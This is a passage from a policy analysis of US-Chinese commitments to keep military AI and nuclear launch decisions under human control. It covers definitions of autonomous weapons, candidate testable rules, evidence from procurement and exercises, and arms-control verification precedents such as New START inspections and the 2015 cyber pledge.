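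China's fullest published definition still seems to be the one in its 2022 United Nations paper, which gives an unacceptable weapon five features:

- it is lethal
- no human intervenes or exercises control during the whole of its task
- nobody can stop it once it has started
- it kills regardless of conditions and targets
- it learns from its surroundings and develops beyond human expectations

The wording suggests that a weapon must have all five features to count, which would exclude almost every weapon now in service. An acceptable weapon, by contrast, may be highly autonomous but must remain under human control, and people must be able to suspend it at any time.

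The Harpy shows how poorly the American and Chinese definitions match. Most analysts would call it autonomous under the American directive, so it would need a senior review before the Pentagon could buy it. It fits neither category in the Chinese paper. It is not "unacceptable" because it attacks only radars and does not learn, and it is not "acceptable" because the crew of the original version cannot suspend it. A joint promise to give up "unacceptable autonomous weapons" would leave both governments free to keep it.

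A UN report in 2024 listed abilities that states think operators need, and some of these could be written directly into a rule, such as limiting the types of target, limiting the area and duration of an attack, and switching the weapon off. Other countries' positions otherwise offer little help. The Congressional Research Service notes that international forums have no agreed definition of a lethal autonomous weapon, and Russia has told the United Nations that it is inappropriate even to discuss "forms and degrees of human involvement".

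A clear definition can also fail to capture how troops use a weapon. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, points out that some American weapons can operate fully autonomously, and that only doctrine and policy make them semi-autonomous in service. Two identical weapons could therefore be classified differently because their crews have different orders.

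### Three rules that a government could test

Bessent's sentence could become any of the following rules, from weakest to strongest. They are illustrations, and neither government has proposed them.

| Rule | Possible wording | What would break it | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed order | Before forces attack another state's territory, troops, ships or aircraft, an officer in the chain of command signs an order naming the objective, area and period | An attack that began before anyone had signed | The regulation, the order and proof of when the officer signed it |
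| Target approval | No weapon attacks until an operator has approved that target, and the operator can still call off the attack. Defence against incoming missiles is exempt | A drone that attacks a tank it found by itself | Weapon settings, test results, training manuals and a record of each approval |
| Informed approval | The operator must also see the evidence for the target, have at least one minute to judge it, and pass regular tests with false targets | An officer who approves nearly everything within seconds | Time spent on each decision, rejection rates and test results |

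The signed-order rule replaces "major" with a list of attacks and "human" with an officer in the chain of command. Both armies almost certainly follow something like it already. It would be useful because the two governments would have to agree on which attacks count and which officers may order them. It would do little to restrain software, since one signature could cover a campaign of several months, during which Harpy drones could seek out and attack radars.

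The target-approval rule would forbid the original Harpy and allow a Harop whose operator chooses the target. Armies would find the rule hard to comply with, because in Ukraine both sides jam the radio links between drones and their operators. Engineers have written software that keeps a drone on its target after the link fails. The operator may have approved that target but can no longer call off the attack. Commanders on both sides would want an exception for the last few hundred metres, and later for the last few kilometres. The missile exemption would also cause disputes, because a radar operator cannot always tell a missile from an aircraft, as the Patriot crew found.

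Much of the evidence for this rule would come from records of approvals, and determining whether those records can be trusted is a separate technical problem. The Senate bill would require the Pentagon to keep some of the relevant data, including a central record of failures and near misses. Liang mentions no plan to share any of it with China.

The informed-approval rule deals with automation bias directly. The most useful evidence would come from tests in which examiners plant false targets in an operator's queue. Suppose an army wants to show that an operator wrongly approves fewer than one false target in ten. If the true rate were exactly one in ten, the operator's chance of rejecting *n* false targets in a row would be 0.9 to the power *n*. That chance falls below 5 percent at *n* = 29, so the operator would have to reject 29 planted targets without a mistake.

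An army could test officers with false targets in a simulator, but people are more careful when they suspect they are being tested. Planting false targets during real operations would be more realistic, but commanders would not permit it if a mistake could kill someone. The one-minute minimum for reviewing a target is easier to measure, but an officer can meet it by pressing "yes" and waiting for the minute to pass. A rejection rate has a similar weakness, because an officer who rejects nothing may be careless or may be working with very good software.

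### What the Lima sentence leaves out

Biden and Xi's Lima sentence on "the decision to use nuclear weapons" has fewer vague words, and its main difficulty is the word "decision". Suppose satellites detect what looks like a missile attack. Software combines their signals with radar data, officers assess whether the attack is real, and staff prepare a short list of responses. The president picks one and crews carry it out. On a narrow reading, the commitment covers only the president's choice. An AI system could raise the alarm, assess the threat and rank the responses, and both governments would still be keeping it as long as a person chose from the list.

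American doctrine would support a broader reading of the Lima commitment. Shanahan reports that its definition of nuclear decision-making includes "the assessment, review, and consultation" that come before an order, so an American official could argue that the commitment already requires people to assess the threat themselves. But Su and colleagues write that in China the term for nuclear command, control and communications refers mainly to software for technical systems, so the two sides do not divide the process into the same parts.

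"AI" also needs a definition. Shanahan saw no evidence of plans to put AI directly into these systems, but participants in a Federation of American Scientists workshop three months after Lima said that AI was already in parts of them, mainly early warning and signals processing. The participants were most likely counting older programs that follow fixed rules, which the United States uses to combine warning data. If a ban on AI covered those programs, the United States would violate it from the first day.

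US policy on human control of nuclear weapons decisions has recently become harder to determine. The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review commits the US to keeping a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and executing a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. In October 2024, Biden's White House issued a framework alongside National Security Memorandum 25 that barred agencies from using AI to remove the human from those actions. A defence law passed that December made it US policy that AI should not compromise the principle of "positive human actions" in carrying out such a decision. In June 2026, Trump rescinded the memorandum "and associated guidance". The published replacement does not mention nuclear weapons, though it promised a classified annex.

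The Senate bill would put a narrow ban into law, covering any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". The committee left out Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's proposal to also ban using AI to choose nuclear targets. China does not appear to have published any comparable domestic rule.

A weak testable version would require each government to publish who can order nuclear use and to confirm that no software can issue a valid order without that person. The evidence would be the published rule and each government's internal audit of how its systems authenticate orders. A stronger version could build on Shanahan's proposal that officials disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options. Each assessment would carry a label that auditors could compare with the software the analysts had used. The strongest version would adopt the American posture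 review's language about "informing and executing" and require officers to confirm any warning without AI, using a second kind of sensor. Checking this would require examining the warning systems, which neither government would let the other do.

Beijing might at least discuss a middle option. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University considers a total ban on AI in nuclear command unrealistic and wants China and the United States to agree on "red lines" instead, as aisafetychina reported in *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. Opposition has also come from countries without nuclear weapons. When the United States was seeking support for a 2023 declaration on military AI, their officials objected to a sentence on human control of nuclear use. According to Su and colleagues, they feared the sentence would make a human decision to use nuclear weapons look legitimate,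 and the final text omitted it.

### Heavy missiles and missiles aimed at the sea

Better definitions would solve only part of the problem. *Trump’s AI mandate*, an opinion article the Washington Examiner published as the Pentagon's deadline expired, argued that the department faced a harder problem than defining terms. Two episodes from nuclear arms control show how a clear rule differs from one that governments can check.

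In the SALT I talks of 1972, the Soviet Union and the United States agreed not to convert launchers for light land-based missiles into launchers for heavy ones, but they never agreed on what "heavy" meant. The American delegation recorded its regret about this and declared that it would consider a missile heavy if it was significantly larger in volume than the Soviet SS-11, the largest light missile then in service. The Soviet delegation did not accept this definition.

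Within a few years the Soviet Union began replacing SS-11s with the SS-19, which had roughly one and a half times the volume. American intelligence could estimate its size well enough to see the difference. The United States raised the matter in the two countries' compliance commission, and critics at home accused the Soviets of cheating. But the Soviet government had never accepted the American definition, so it had broken no shared rule. More satellites would not have prevented the dispute. SALT II settled the question in 1979 by counting only missiles heavier than the SS-19 as heavy. Bessent's account of Shenzhen has the same weakness as the American declaration of 1972, since it is one side's statement of what a shared promise means.

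The non-targeting pledges had the opposite fault. In January 1994 Presidents Clinton and Yeltsin promised to stop aiming their long-range nuclear missiles at each other's countries by 30 May. Clinton and the Chinese president, Jiang Zemin, made a similar pledge in Beijing in June 1998. The wording left little to argue about, because a missile either has a target in the other country or does not. But the target is data in a guidance computer, which no satellite can read, and neither pledge provided for inspections. Crews could also restore the old targets within minutes.

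The pledges may still have had some use. The United States aimed its land-based missiles at the open ocean, so an accidental launch would probably have done less harm. Bruce Blair, a former American missile officer who studied both arsenals, argued that Russia's pledge offered no such protection. He said a Russian missile launched by accident would revert to its wartime target, but outsiders had no way to check this.

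A rule can therefore be precise without being verifiable, and a rule on military AI needs to be both. If Washington and Beijing agreed that every armed drone must have an operator's approval before attacking, the rule could be as clear as the 1994 pledge. But on a drone that can also attack by itself, the approval step may be only a software setting, which a crew could change as quickly as a missile's target. It would be better to promise that drones will lack the sensors and computer needed to find targets on their own, because the owner would have to rebuild a drone before breaking the rule.

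## Judging conduct from outside

The United States and China do not let each other examine their military software, so each has to start with what it can find out alone. Negotiators call a state's own satellites, radars and signals interception "national technical means". Anyone can also read published regulations, purchase notices and voting records. These sources give analysts clues, some much stronger than others, but none of them shows an officer deciding whether to attack.

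### How much a statement proves

An analyst can weigh such clues using Bayes' rule, a formula from probability theory. The analyst starts with the odds that a government is complying. For each clue, the analyst multiplies those odds by the chance of seeing the clue if the government complies, divided by the chance of seeing it if the government does not.

Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 50 percent chance, or odds of 1 to 1, that a country keeps its military AI under human control. The country's leader then says that AI should remain under human control. Assume that a complying government would say this 90 percent of the time and a violating one 80 percent of the time, since such a statement is easy to make. The analyst multiplies the odds by 0.9 divided by 0.8, or 1.125, which raises the estimated chance to about 53 percent.

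The country then publishes an order that requires an operator's approval for every strike. If a complying country is five times as likely to publish such an order as a non-complying one, the odds of compliance become 1.125 times 5, or about 5.6 to 1, which is a probability of about 85 percent. These figures are invented, and a sceptic who started at 10 percent would reach only about 38 percent after both the speech and the order. But the order raises either analyst's estimate far more than the speech does.

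On the same figures, a refusal to make the statement is more informative than the statement itself. A state that complies would refuse 10 percent of the time and one that violates 20 percent, so a refusal would lower the estimated probability of compliance from 50 to 33 percent. Beijing's reluctance before Lima to promise human control over nuclear use was therefore worth noticing, although China had other reasons to be reluctant.

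Repeating a statement adds little evidence. Ten independent statements would raise belief from 50 to about 76 percent, but Xi's remarks at the White House and in Shenzhen were nearly the same sentence, probably from the same officials, so the second gave outsiders almost no new information.

### Doctrine and regulations

A published order is better evidence than a speech because the army's own officers read it. A government that secretly wanted software to approve strikes would have to tell many of them to ignore the order, and any of them could reveal that instruction.

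The United States publishes far more about its military AI than China does. Outsiders can read the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, auditors' reports, congressional hearings and budget requests that run to thousands of pages. For the 2026 fiscal year, the Pentagon requested $13.4 billion for autonomy and autonomous systems. CNAS notes that the United States has also published principles for military AI, and that 54 other countries support an international framework reflecting them. China publishes its total defence spending and sometimes divides it into personnel, training and equipment, but these figures do not show how much it spends on AI. In November 2020, China's military leadership announced new rules for joint operations but did not publish the text.

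Because of this difference, silence from Beijing is weaker evidence of a violation than silence from Washington. Suppose a complying Chinese government would publish an order on human approval 10 percent of the time and a violating one 2 percent. Publication would multiply the odds of compliance by five, as before, but silence would multiply them by 0.90 divided by 0.98, lowering the analyst's estimate only from 53 percent to 51. For the United States, the figures might be 80 and 16 percent. Publication would again multiply the odds by five, but silence would lower the estimate from 53 percent to 21. On this reasoning, the Trump administration's withdrawal of earlier guidance on AI in nuclear decisions deserves more attention than the absence of a Chinese equivalent.

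Militaries can bypass a written rule. In the 1960s the Pentagon fitted coded locks to its Minuteman missiles so that crews could not launch them without higher authorization. Bruce Blair, a former missile officer, later said that the Air Force had set the codes to eight zeros so that they would not delay a launch. The Air Force denied it. If Blair was right, a foreign analyst who had read the rule and seen the lock would still have been wrong about who could launch the missiles.

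With nuclear forces, outsiders may not know which equipment a rule covers. Su and colleagues say the structure of nuclear command systems is opaque and varies significantly between countries.

### Purchases

China's army publishes many of its contracts, partly because it wants private companies to bid. Researchers have used them to work out what the army wants AI to do.

*Harnessed Lightning*, an early study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, examined 343 contracts for AI equipment from April to November 2020 and identified 273 suppliers, most of them private technology companies founded after 2010. The army bought software for command and for automated targeting less often than any other kind, and most of those systems seemed meant to support human decisions. The sample contained no sign of a focus on lethal autonomous weapons or automated nuclear launch.

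For *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, from the same centre, McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025) collected a larger sample of 2,857 notices of AI-related awards from January 2023 to December 2024. They found 1,560 organisations that had won at least one award, then looked closely at the 338 that had won two or more, sorting them into state-owned enterprises, research institutions and "nontraditional vendors". The nontraditional vendors won 764 contracts, according to Army Recognition's *How civilian tech is powering China's army to rival the US*. The smaller sample averages about 43 contracts a month and the larger one about 119, but the researchers gathered them in different ways, so the difference is only a rough sign of growth.

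The reassuring result from 2020 may also be out of date. Researchers from the centre later analysed thousands of purchase requests spanning three years. They found China's army testing AI for unmanned combat vehicles, ship tracking and finding targets on land, at sea and in space, according to The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI*. The requests also covered autonomous decision-making systems.

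Analysts can learn more from contract notices when they match them with other documents. In January 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University published a study of automated "kill webs", which would deploy weapons in a sea battle and adjust as the fighting changed. Six days later, the army announced that the university had won a contract to develop the idea, as Chin (2025) reported in *China Is Using the Private Sector to Advance Military AI*. It was the university's seventh public contract for military AI since the start of 2023, and seven more followed by the end of 2024. Together, the study and the contract are good evidence that the army wants software to assign weapons, but they don't show whether an officer would have to approve each assignment, which is what a promise of human control is about.

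The choice of search terms also affects the results. For *Artificial Intelligence and the People's Liberation Army* (2025), the data company Datenna searched more than 850,000 Chinese military purchase records for words meaning "smart" and "intelligence", and flagged 1,617 tenders. Such a search could pick up a smart warehouse and miss a targeting program whose record doesn't use those words.

Secrecy causes the most serious bias in procurement records, because an army is unlikely to advertise its most sensitive purchases. The lack of a tender for automated nuclear launch is therefore weak evidence that nobody is building it. Even the Pentagon, which announces its larger unclassified contracts every working day, has secret programmes. A contract may also come years before a working weapon, so procurement records are better evidence of what an army hopes to have than of how it fights today.

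### Exercises, parades and wreckage

Observers of an exercise can see how many drones each operator handles. A soldier who supervises two hundred cannot judge every target, whatever the regulations require. Observers can also see what the drones do when someone jams the radio links. Drones that turn back probably depend on their operators, while drones that carry on and hit targets do not.

Armies choose what to show, and what they show may not reveal how much control a person has over a weapon. During an exercise with Cambodia in May 2024, Chinese troops displayed a robot dog with a rifle on its back, and viewers of the footage could not tell how much of the aiming and firing a soldier controlled. In American tests in 2023, AI flew a modified F-16 in mock dogfights with safety pilots on board. An outside observer could have seen the pilots and assumed they were flying the jet.

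Parades are even weaker evidence of conduct. Beijing's parade in September 2025 featured underwater drones, unmanned ground vehicles and autonomous combat aircraft designed to accompany piloted jets, The Decoder reported. An aircraft on a trailer may be a mock-up, and a working one may fire only on an operator's order.

Battlefield wreckage is better evidence. In 2025 Ukrainian military intelligence examined a Russian drone called the V2U and reported that it carried a small computer with an Nvidia processor, which allowed it to search for and select targets by itself. Such evidence could help check a promise to build drones without the hardware for finding targets. But it could expose a violation only after somebody had used the drone in a war and lost it.

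Accounts of combat often go beyond what investigators have established. In 2021 a United Nations panel on Libya wrote that drones, including the Turkish-made Kargu-2, had "hunted down" retreating fighters in 2020. The panel described the Kargu-2 as able to attack without a data link to its operator, and news outlets reported what might be the first killing by an autonomous weapon. But the panel did not say that anyone died in such an attack, or show that the drones had chosen their own targets. The manufacturer said an operator has to select the target.

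### Satellites and intelligence

Analysts can use satellite images to count drones and the vehicles from which crews control them. A unit with a hundred drones and four control vehicles probably cannot give every drone its own operator. Listeners can often detect a transmission without being able to read it, so interception can show when signals were sent. If a drone attacked with no signal from its controllers, it either chose the target itself or had the crew's approval before take-off. A signal just before the attack could mean that a person approved it, but a computer could also have sent it automatically.

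Informants and intercepted orders could reveal much more, though governments cannot count on getting them in time. The Soviet Union signed the treaty banning biological weapons in 1972, but Western governments did not grasp the scale of its programme until Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of the programme's institutes, defected in 1989.

Governments can disagree even about physical events they have built sensors to detect. The United States accuses China of carrying out a prohibited nuclear test in 2020. China denies it, and the organisation that monitors nuclear tests worldwide has not been able to substantiate the charge, according to Chatham House. It is harder to detect that a drone crew has switched off an approval step, because doing so produces no signal of its own, while an explosion shakes the ground.

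### The 2015 promise on commercial hacking

The closest precedent for a bilateral promise about this kind of hidden conduct is a US-Chinese commitment on cyber theft. On 25 September 2015, during Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, he and President Obama announced that "neither country's government will conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property", including trade secrets and other confidential business information. The promise applied only to theft "with the intent of providing competitive advantages to companies or commercial sectors".

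Because of that last condition, the promise did not cover ordinary spying. Earlier in 2015, American officials had discovered that hackers they linked to China had stolen the records of more than 21 million people from the US government's personnel agency, a theft the new promise would not have forbidden.

The agreement was much more formal than anything the two countries have on military AI. Both governments published the commitment and set up a ministerial dialogue, which had held three rounds by December 2016. The US attorney general and the secretary of homeland security led the American side. Neither government gave the other a right to inspect anything, but outsiders could get evidence from security firms, which companies pay to find the traces hackers often leave on their networks.

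One of those firms, FireEye, published a count in June 2016 of 262 break-ins since early 2013 by 72 groups that it believed worked from China or for its government. Of these, 182 were into American networks, and the rest were in 25 other countries. FireEye saw about 60 active break-ins a month in early 2013 but fewer than ten by May 2016.

The decline in theft began in mid-2014, more than a year before Obama and Xi announced the promise, so the promise cannot explain all of it. American pressure fits the timing better. In May 2014 US prosecutors charged five Chinese army officers with hacking American companies, and in August 2015 the press reported that the White House was preparing sanctions. Xi may have decided to reduce the theft because of that pressure, in which case the promise resulted from the same decision.

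Chinese domestic politics may also explain the change. Xi was reorganising the armed forces and bringing their hacking units under closer central control. His anti-corruption campaign also made it riskier for officers to steal secrets for companies on the side. FireEye gave weight to both the military reforms and the American pressure, and treated the agreement as one event in a change already under way.

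The hackers may also have become harder to catch. Some of the work appears to have moved from army units to the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence service, whose hackers were more careful. If so, FireEye's count would have fallen faster than the theft itself. Another security firm, CrowdStrike, reported that hackers it linked to the Chinese government tried to break into a customer's network the day after the announcement. Detected break-ins would fall under any of these explanations, so the count could not show which were correct.

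The United States took three years to find that China had breached the agreement. In November 2018 Rob Joyce, a senior official at the National Security Agency, said China was "well beyond the bounds" of the agreement. The next month, prosecutors charged two Chinese men with breaking into companies that manage other firms' computer systems, and said the men had worked with the Ministry of State Security. Rod Rosenstein, the deputy attorney general, said the hacking violated the 2015 promise. The Chinese government called the accusations fabricated. The two countries were in a trade war by then, so the American government had a motive to publicise Chinese misconduct, but the indictment named the men and described their methods and types of victim in some detail.

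CNAS cites the deal as an example of Beijing's "poor record" in keeping bilateral commitments. That seems fair for 2018, but it is too simple for 2016, when the theft that outsiders could see had dropped sharply, for whatever reason.

FireEye's exercise would be harder to repeat for military AI. FireEye had more than two years of figures from before the promise, but nobody has published how often either army's weapons attack without an operator's approval, so an analyst could not tell whether the number had fallen. Victims could also provide less evidence. A company can find an intruder's software on its own computers, but survivors of a drone strike cannot tell from the damage whether an operator approved it.

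### What has followed Lima

The US and China do not seem to have held any official talks on AI in nuclear command in the two years since Biden and Xi's statement in Lima. In May 2026 CNAS proposed that experts from both governments work out what the commitment means in practice. The dialogue that began in September runs through the trade teams instead, and its known agenda does not include nuclear weapons. In ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026), Sarah Kreps of Cornell University said that both governments want to avoid a catastrophe, but that it is hard for them to take "aggressive action together" because they value AI in their competition.

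Votes at the United Nations are another public record of what the two governments will accept. The UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence*, a resolution of 1 December 2025, demanded human control and oversight of nuclear command systems. It also urged nuclear-armed states to publish national policies saying that AI in these systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions" on nuclear use. The resolution quotes the Lima sentence. It passed by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions, according to RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI Nuclear Nexus*. The United States voted against it and China abstained.

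These votes do not measure compliance. Britain and France also voted no, although both have promised human control over a wider range of nuclear actions than China has. They and the United States objected that the text did not reflect the benefits AI could bring to nuclear command. Russia thought the nuclear-armed states should discuss the subject among themselves first. RSIS describes China's reasoning as similar to that of the other nuclear powers, so China's abstention should not count as support.

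The resolution suggests how other countries now see the American position. It attributes the broad promise about "informing and executing" nuclear decisions only to France and Britain, although the United States made the same promise with them in 2022. The drafters may have thought it enough to mention the United States in connection with Lima, but a reader who knew only this text would conclude that the United States had promised no more than China.

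The American position on military AI in general has changed. The United States supported a UN resolution on the subject in 2024 but opposed a similar one in 2025, warning that it could lead to "a global governance regime" (Klare, 2025, *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*). The General Assembly adopted the 2025 resolution by 167 votes to 5, and the UN record does not list China among the opponents or the abstainers. The resolution led to a meeting in Geneva from 15 to 17 June 2026, the first of its kind under UN auspices according to Klare (2026, *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*). The meeting was an informal exchange of views, so it could not commit either country to anything.

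Nuclear-armed states had a chance to write human control into a text of their own at the 2026 review of the Non-Proliferation Treaty in New York. An early draft of the outcome document called for effective human control over nuclear weapons at all times. The Arms Control Association's *Crosswinds Swirl Around 11th NPT RevCon in Week Two* reports that many delegations supported this, and that several wanted the text to require human control explicitly for decisions on nuclear use. InDepthNews, in a sharply critical account, reported that only Russia had opposed the language on AI in nuclear command, but that it then disappeared from the draft. If that account is right, neither Washington nor Beijing blocked the language.

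The five nuclear-armed states that the treaty recognises did work together to remove other specific commitments, as *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) describes. The conference ended without agreement on 22 May, chiefly because of a dispute between the United States and Iran. This also deprived outsiders of a possible source of information, since the final draft provided for structured discussion of the nuclear-armed states' national reports at the next review, due in 2031.

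Trump and Xi met in Beijing while that conference was in session. Chatham House had suggested that they reaffirm the Lima commitment there, which would have helped the negotiators in New York. They do not seem to have issued such a statement.

Neither government has changed its position at more recent meetings. On 21 November, two days after the Shenzhen summit, CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reported that opposition from the United States, Russia and other large arms producers had weakened the outcome of talks on autonomous weapons. A government can reject new international rules and still keep people in control of its weapons. But if Trump and Xi had just agreed to the rule Bessent described, their governments could easily have announced it at these talks.

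On 4 December, the 75 states that have joined a treaty banning nuclear weapons called on all nuclear-armed countries to keep those weapons under human control. All nine countries that have or probably have nuclear weapons boycotted the conference, 95.5 WSB's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026) reported. They reject the treaty as a whole, so their absence is not evidence of their views on AI.

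### A ladder of progress

The table grades the two countries' progress, from the cheapest step to the most demanding.

| Step | What it would mean for military AI | The US-Chinese record in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| One-sided claim | One government says that both have made a promise | Bessent's account of Shenzhen |
| Matching texts | Both publish the same commitment | Lima, for the decision to use nuclear weapons |
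| Named offices | Each names the officials who will carry it out | Trade teams for AI in general, and no defence office |
| Agreed terms | Both accept the same definitions and exceptions | None |
| Domestic rules | Each army orders its own forces to comply | An American directive under revision, and no public Chinese equivalent |
| Exchanged data | Each regularly gives the other records or figures | None |
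| Inspection | Each lets the other examine units or equipment | None |

The two countries issued matching texts on military AI in 2024 but have gone no further. Their 2015 promise on hacking had both matching texts and named officials within weeks.

Governments sometimes adopt a domestic rule before making a related commitment with another country. The Pentagon issued its first directive on autonomous weapons in 2012, twelve years before the Lima meeting, so the directive is not evidence that the talks with China are succeeding. A domestic rule would be better evidence if it cited the shared commitment or used definitions both countries had accepted.

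Even inspection does not guarantee compliance. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to give up all their land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. They exchanged data and inspected each other's sites until 2001. In 2014 the United States announced that Russia had broken the treaty by testing a banned cruise missile, which it had detected through its own intelligence.

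Publishing a domestic rule is the step either government could take soonest, because it needs no negotiation. China could order its nuclear forces to follow the Lima sentence and publish the order without revealing how many warheads it has or how its warning software works. If the classified annex to its new AI policy has a section on nuclear decisions, the United States could publish that section.

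## Declarations, visits and incident channels

Either government can publish a rule on military AI on its own, but checking whether units follow it requires some help from the army concerned. That help can range from completing a questionnaire to letting a foreign officer walk around a drone base. Both countries have given some help of this kind on other subjects.

### From questionnaires to observed exercises

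In an exchange of declarations, each army answers the same written questions. Questions about human control could include which ranks may approve a strike, which weapons may fire without approval, and who may suspend the rule in wartime. India and Pakistan have exchanged lists of their nuclear sites every January since 1992, despite several crises and some fighting. Washington and Beijing already have a channel for this in a 2014 memorandum, which allows but does not require their defence ministries to notify each other of major policy papers and invite observers to exercises. If an army lies in its declaration, an analyst who later recovers a drone without an approval step can compare it with a specific written answer.

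A notification reports a single event, usually in advance. Since 1988 Washington and Moscow have promised each other at least 24 hours' notice of long-range missile launches, and China has had a similar agreement with Russia since 2009. For AI, an army might give 30 days' notice before a unit first receives a weapon that can choose its own targets. Notices work best for events that the other side can detect anyway, such as a missile launch seen by satellite, because it can then tell when a required notice was not sent. They work less well for software updates, which satellites cannot detect.

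In a demonstration, one army shows the other how a weapon or procedure works. A crew could fly an armed drone over dummy tanks and withhold approval while the visitors watched it circle without firing. The visitors would learn that the drone can wait for a person's approval, but not whether it always does. The United States and Russia disagreed over a similar question under New START, their last nuclear arms treaty. The United States altered 56 submarine launch tubes and 41 B-52 bombers so that they could no longer be used for nuclear weapons, but Russia said it could not confirm that the changes were permanent. A software setting would be much harder to accept than those hardware changes.

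Observers at an exercise could count how many drones each operator handles and measure how long approvals take. It is harder to decide which exercises to open to them. Under the Vienna Document, a European agreement, governments invite observers to exercises with at least 13,000 troops. In 2017 Russia and Belarus announced a joint exercise with 12,700, and several NATO governments thought the true number was far higher. If an AI agreement opened exercises with fifty or more armed drones, we should expect governments to announce some exercises just below that threshold.

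### Eighteen inspections a year

New START allowed each side eighteen inspections a year, ten of them at bases with deployed weapons. Inspectors gave little more than a day's notice and named the base only after landing. At a missile base they chose one missile, and the crew opened its front end so the inspectors could count the warheads, which stayed under covers that hid their design. The two countries completed 328 inspections. They also exchanged more than 25,000 notifications, or almost six a day over twelve years, according to *Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers* (Gottemoeller and Zhukov, 2023).

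Because the inspectors chose which missiles to check, a few visits had a good chance of catching a violation. If a government had put extra warheads on one missile in ten, a year of visits to ten randomly chosen missiles would have caught it about two times in three, since the chance that all ten would look normal is 0.9 to the power 10, or about 35 percent.

An AI inspection could copy this method. Inspectors would choose a drone from storage, connect it to a test rig that simulates a battlefield, and see whether it attacks without approval. But the calculation assumes that nobody alters the drone before the inspectors reach it. A crew could restore an approval step before the inspectors entered the site, whereas removing warheads from a missile is slow, heavy work.

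Inspections under New START stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia barred American inspectors in August 2022, saying that sanctions kept its own inspectors from travelling, and suspended its participation in the treaty in February 2023. The treaty expired three years later. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) names Russia's war in Ukraine and American concern about China's nuclear build-up as key reasons it was not extended. Visits under a political commitment would be even easier to cancel than these inspections, which a binding treaty required.

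China has accepted military inspections before, though not from Americans. Gottemoeller and Zhukov describe two agreements it made with Russia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Tajikistan. The 1996 agreement restricts exercises near the border and requires a yearly exchange of data on the forces there. The 1997 agreement reduces forces within 100 kilometres of the border and provides for four inspections a year. These agreements suggest that China's objection to inspection depends on who is inspecting and what they would see. They don't mean Beijing would admit Americans to a drone unit, since troops in a border strip are much easier to count than software settings are to check.

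### The maritime talks

American and Chinese officers already meet regularly under the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement of 1998 to discuss the safety of their ships and aircraft. China Military Online's *China, US hold annual session of 2026 Military Maritime Consultative Agreement* (2026) reports that they met in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November, while Trump and Xi were in Shenzhen, and reviewed how both sides had applied a 2014 memorandum on safe encounters. These talks come closer to verification than anything the two countries do on AI, because both navies are present at an encounter and can compare what they recorded.

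Beijing has often used the meetings to show displeasure. After a quarrel over the agenda, its delegation did not attend a session planned for December 2020. In August 2022 it cancelled the maritime talks and two other military dialogues because Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House of Representatives, had visited Taiwan. They resumed only in April 2024. The Pentagon counted more than 180 risky Chinese intercepts of US aircraft in the two years to autumn 2023. Washington has also cut contacts. In 2018 it withdrew China's invitation to a large Pacific naval exercise that the Chinese navy had joined twice.

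In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren take such precedents as a sign that the two countries can sustain a dialogue if it meets regularly, stays narrow and is useful to both. That seems right for ordinary years. But a check on military AI would be most valuable in a crisis over Taiwan, and disputes over Taiwan have led Beijing to cancel talks before.

A separate military working group on crisis communication held its fourth meeting in Washington on 2 and 3 November 2026, according to Global Times' *Chinese and US defense establishments maintain coordination on dialogues at different levels* (2026). The Chinese defence ministry spoke of avoiding "misunderstanding and miscalculation" but did not mention AI. The group is the obvious forum for the crisis memorandum that the two militaries promised in September. The Russian magazine Profile, citing the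 South China Morning Post, reported in mid-November that disagreements inside the US administration were slowing work on the memorandum.

### The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers

Washington and Moscow built a more reliable channel. In September 1987 they agreed to set up Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers in the State Department and the Soviet defence ministry, connected by a secure line. American staff work around the clock, translating incoming messages immediately and passing them to the right agencies. Staff at both centres test the line every two hours, and Gottemoeller and Zhukov report that it stayed open after Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022, when most other contact stopped.

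Two US senators, Sam Nunn and John Warner, had wanted the centres to host discussions of nuclear doctrine and help manage crises, but the final agreement limited them to the secure exchange of notices. According to CIA reports from the talks, Soviet negotiators insisted that these notices cover only nuclear matters. In its first year the American centre exchanged 1,800 messages under two agreements. By 2023 it served thirteen agreements and more than fifty foreign partners, and had carried cyber notices for a decade.

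Gottemoeller, who was the chief American negotiator of New START, and Zhukov admit that there is little public evidence that the centres have prevented anything, but they compare two episodes. On 11 September 2001 the United States put its forces on high alert while the Pentagon's own link to the Russian military was down. The deputy secretary of state used the centre to assure Moscow that the alert was not aimed at Russia. This line, run by diplomats, worked because somebody on the Russian side passed the message on. In January 1995 Norway told the Russian foreign ministry that it would launch a research rocket, but the message never reached the crews of the early-warning system. They detected the launch, and President Boris Yeltsin and his commanders spent several minutes considering whether to activate the briefcases used to order a nuclear strike.

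### What is missing from the AI incident channel

The September 2026 announcement of the AI incident channel did not specify how the channel would work. According to EconoTimes, Bessent said that either government should be able to warn the other quickly of a serious incident involving its own models. That suggests each side would report its own incidents, but it does not define "serious".

The published texts name no staff, require no warnings, set no deadline for replies, and include no procedure for unanswered messages. EconoTimes cites Christopher LaRoche's argument in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that, without shared criteria, one country could mistake the other's technical failure for an attack. It is also not public whether weapons are covered. A drone that strays across a border may not fit the description of an AI incident, though a stolen chatbot clearly does.

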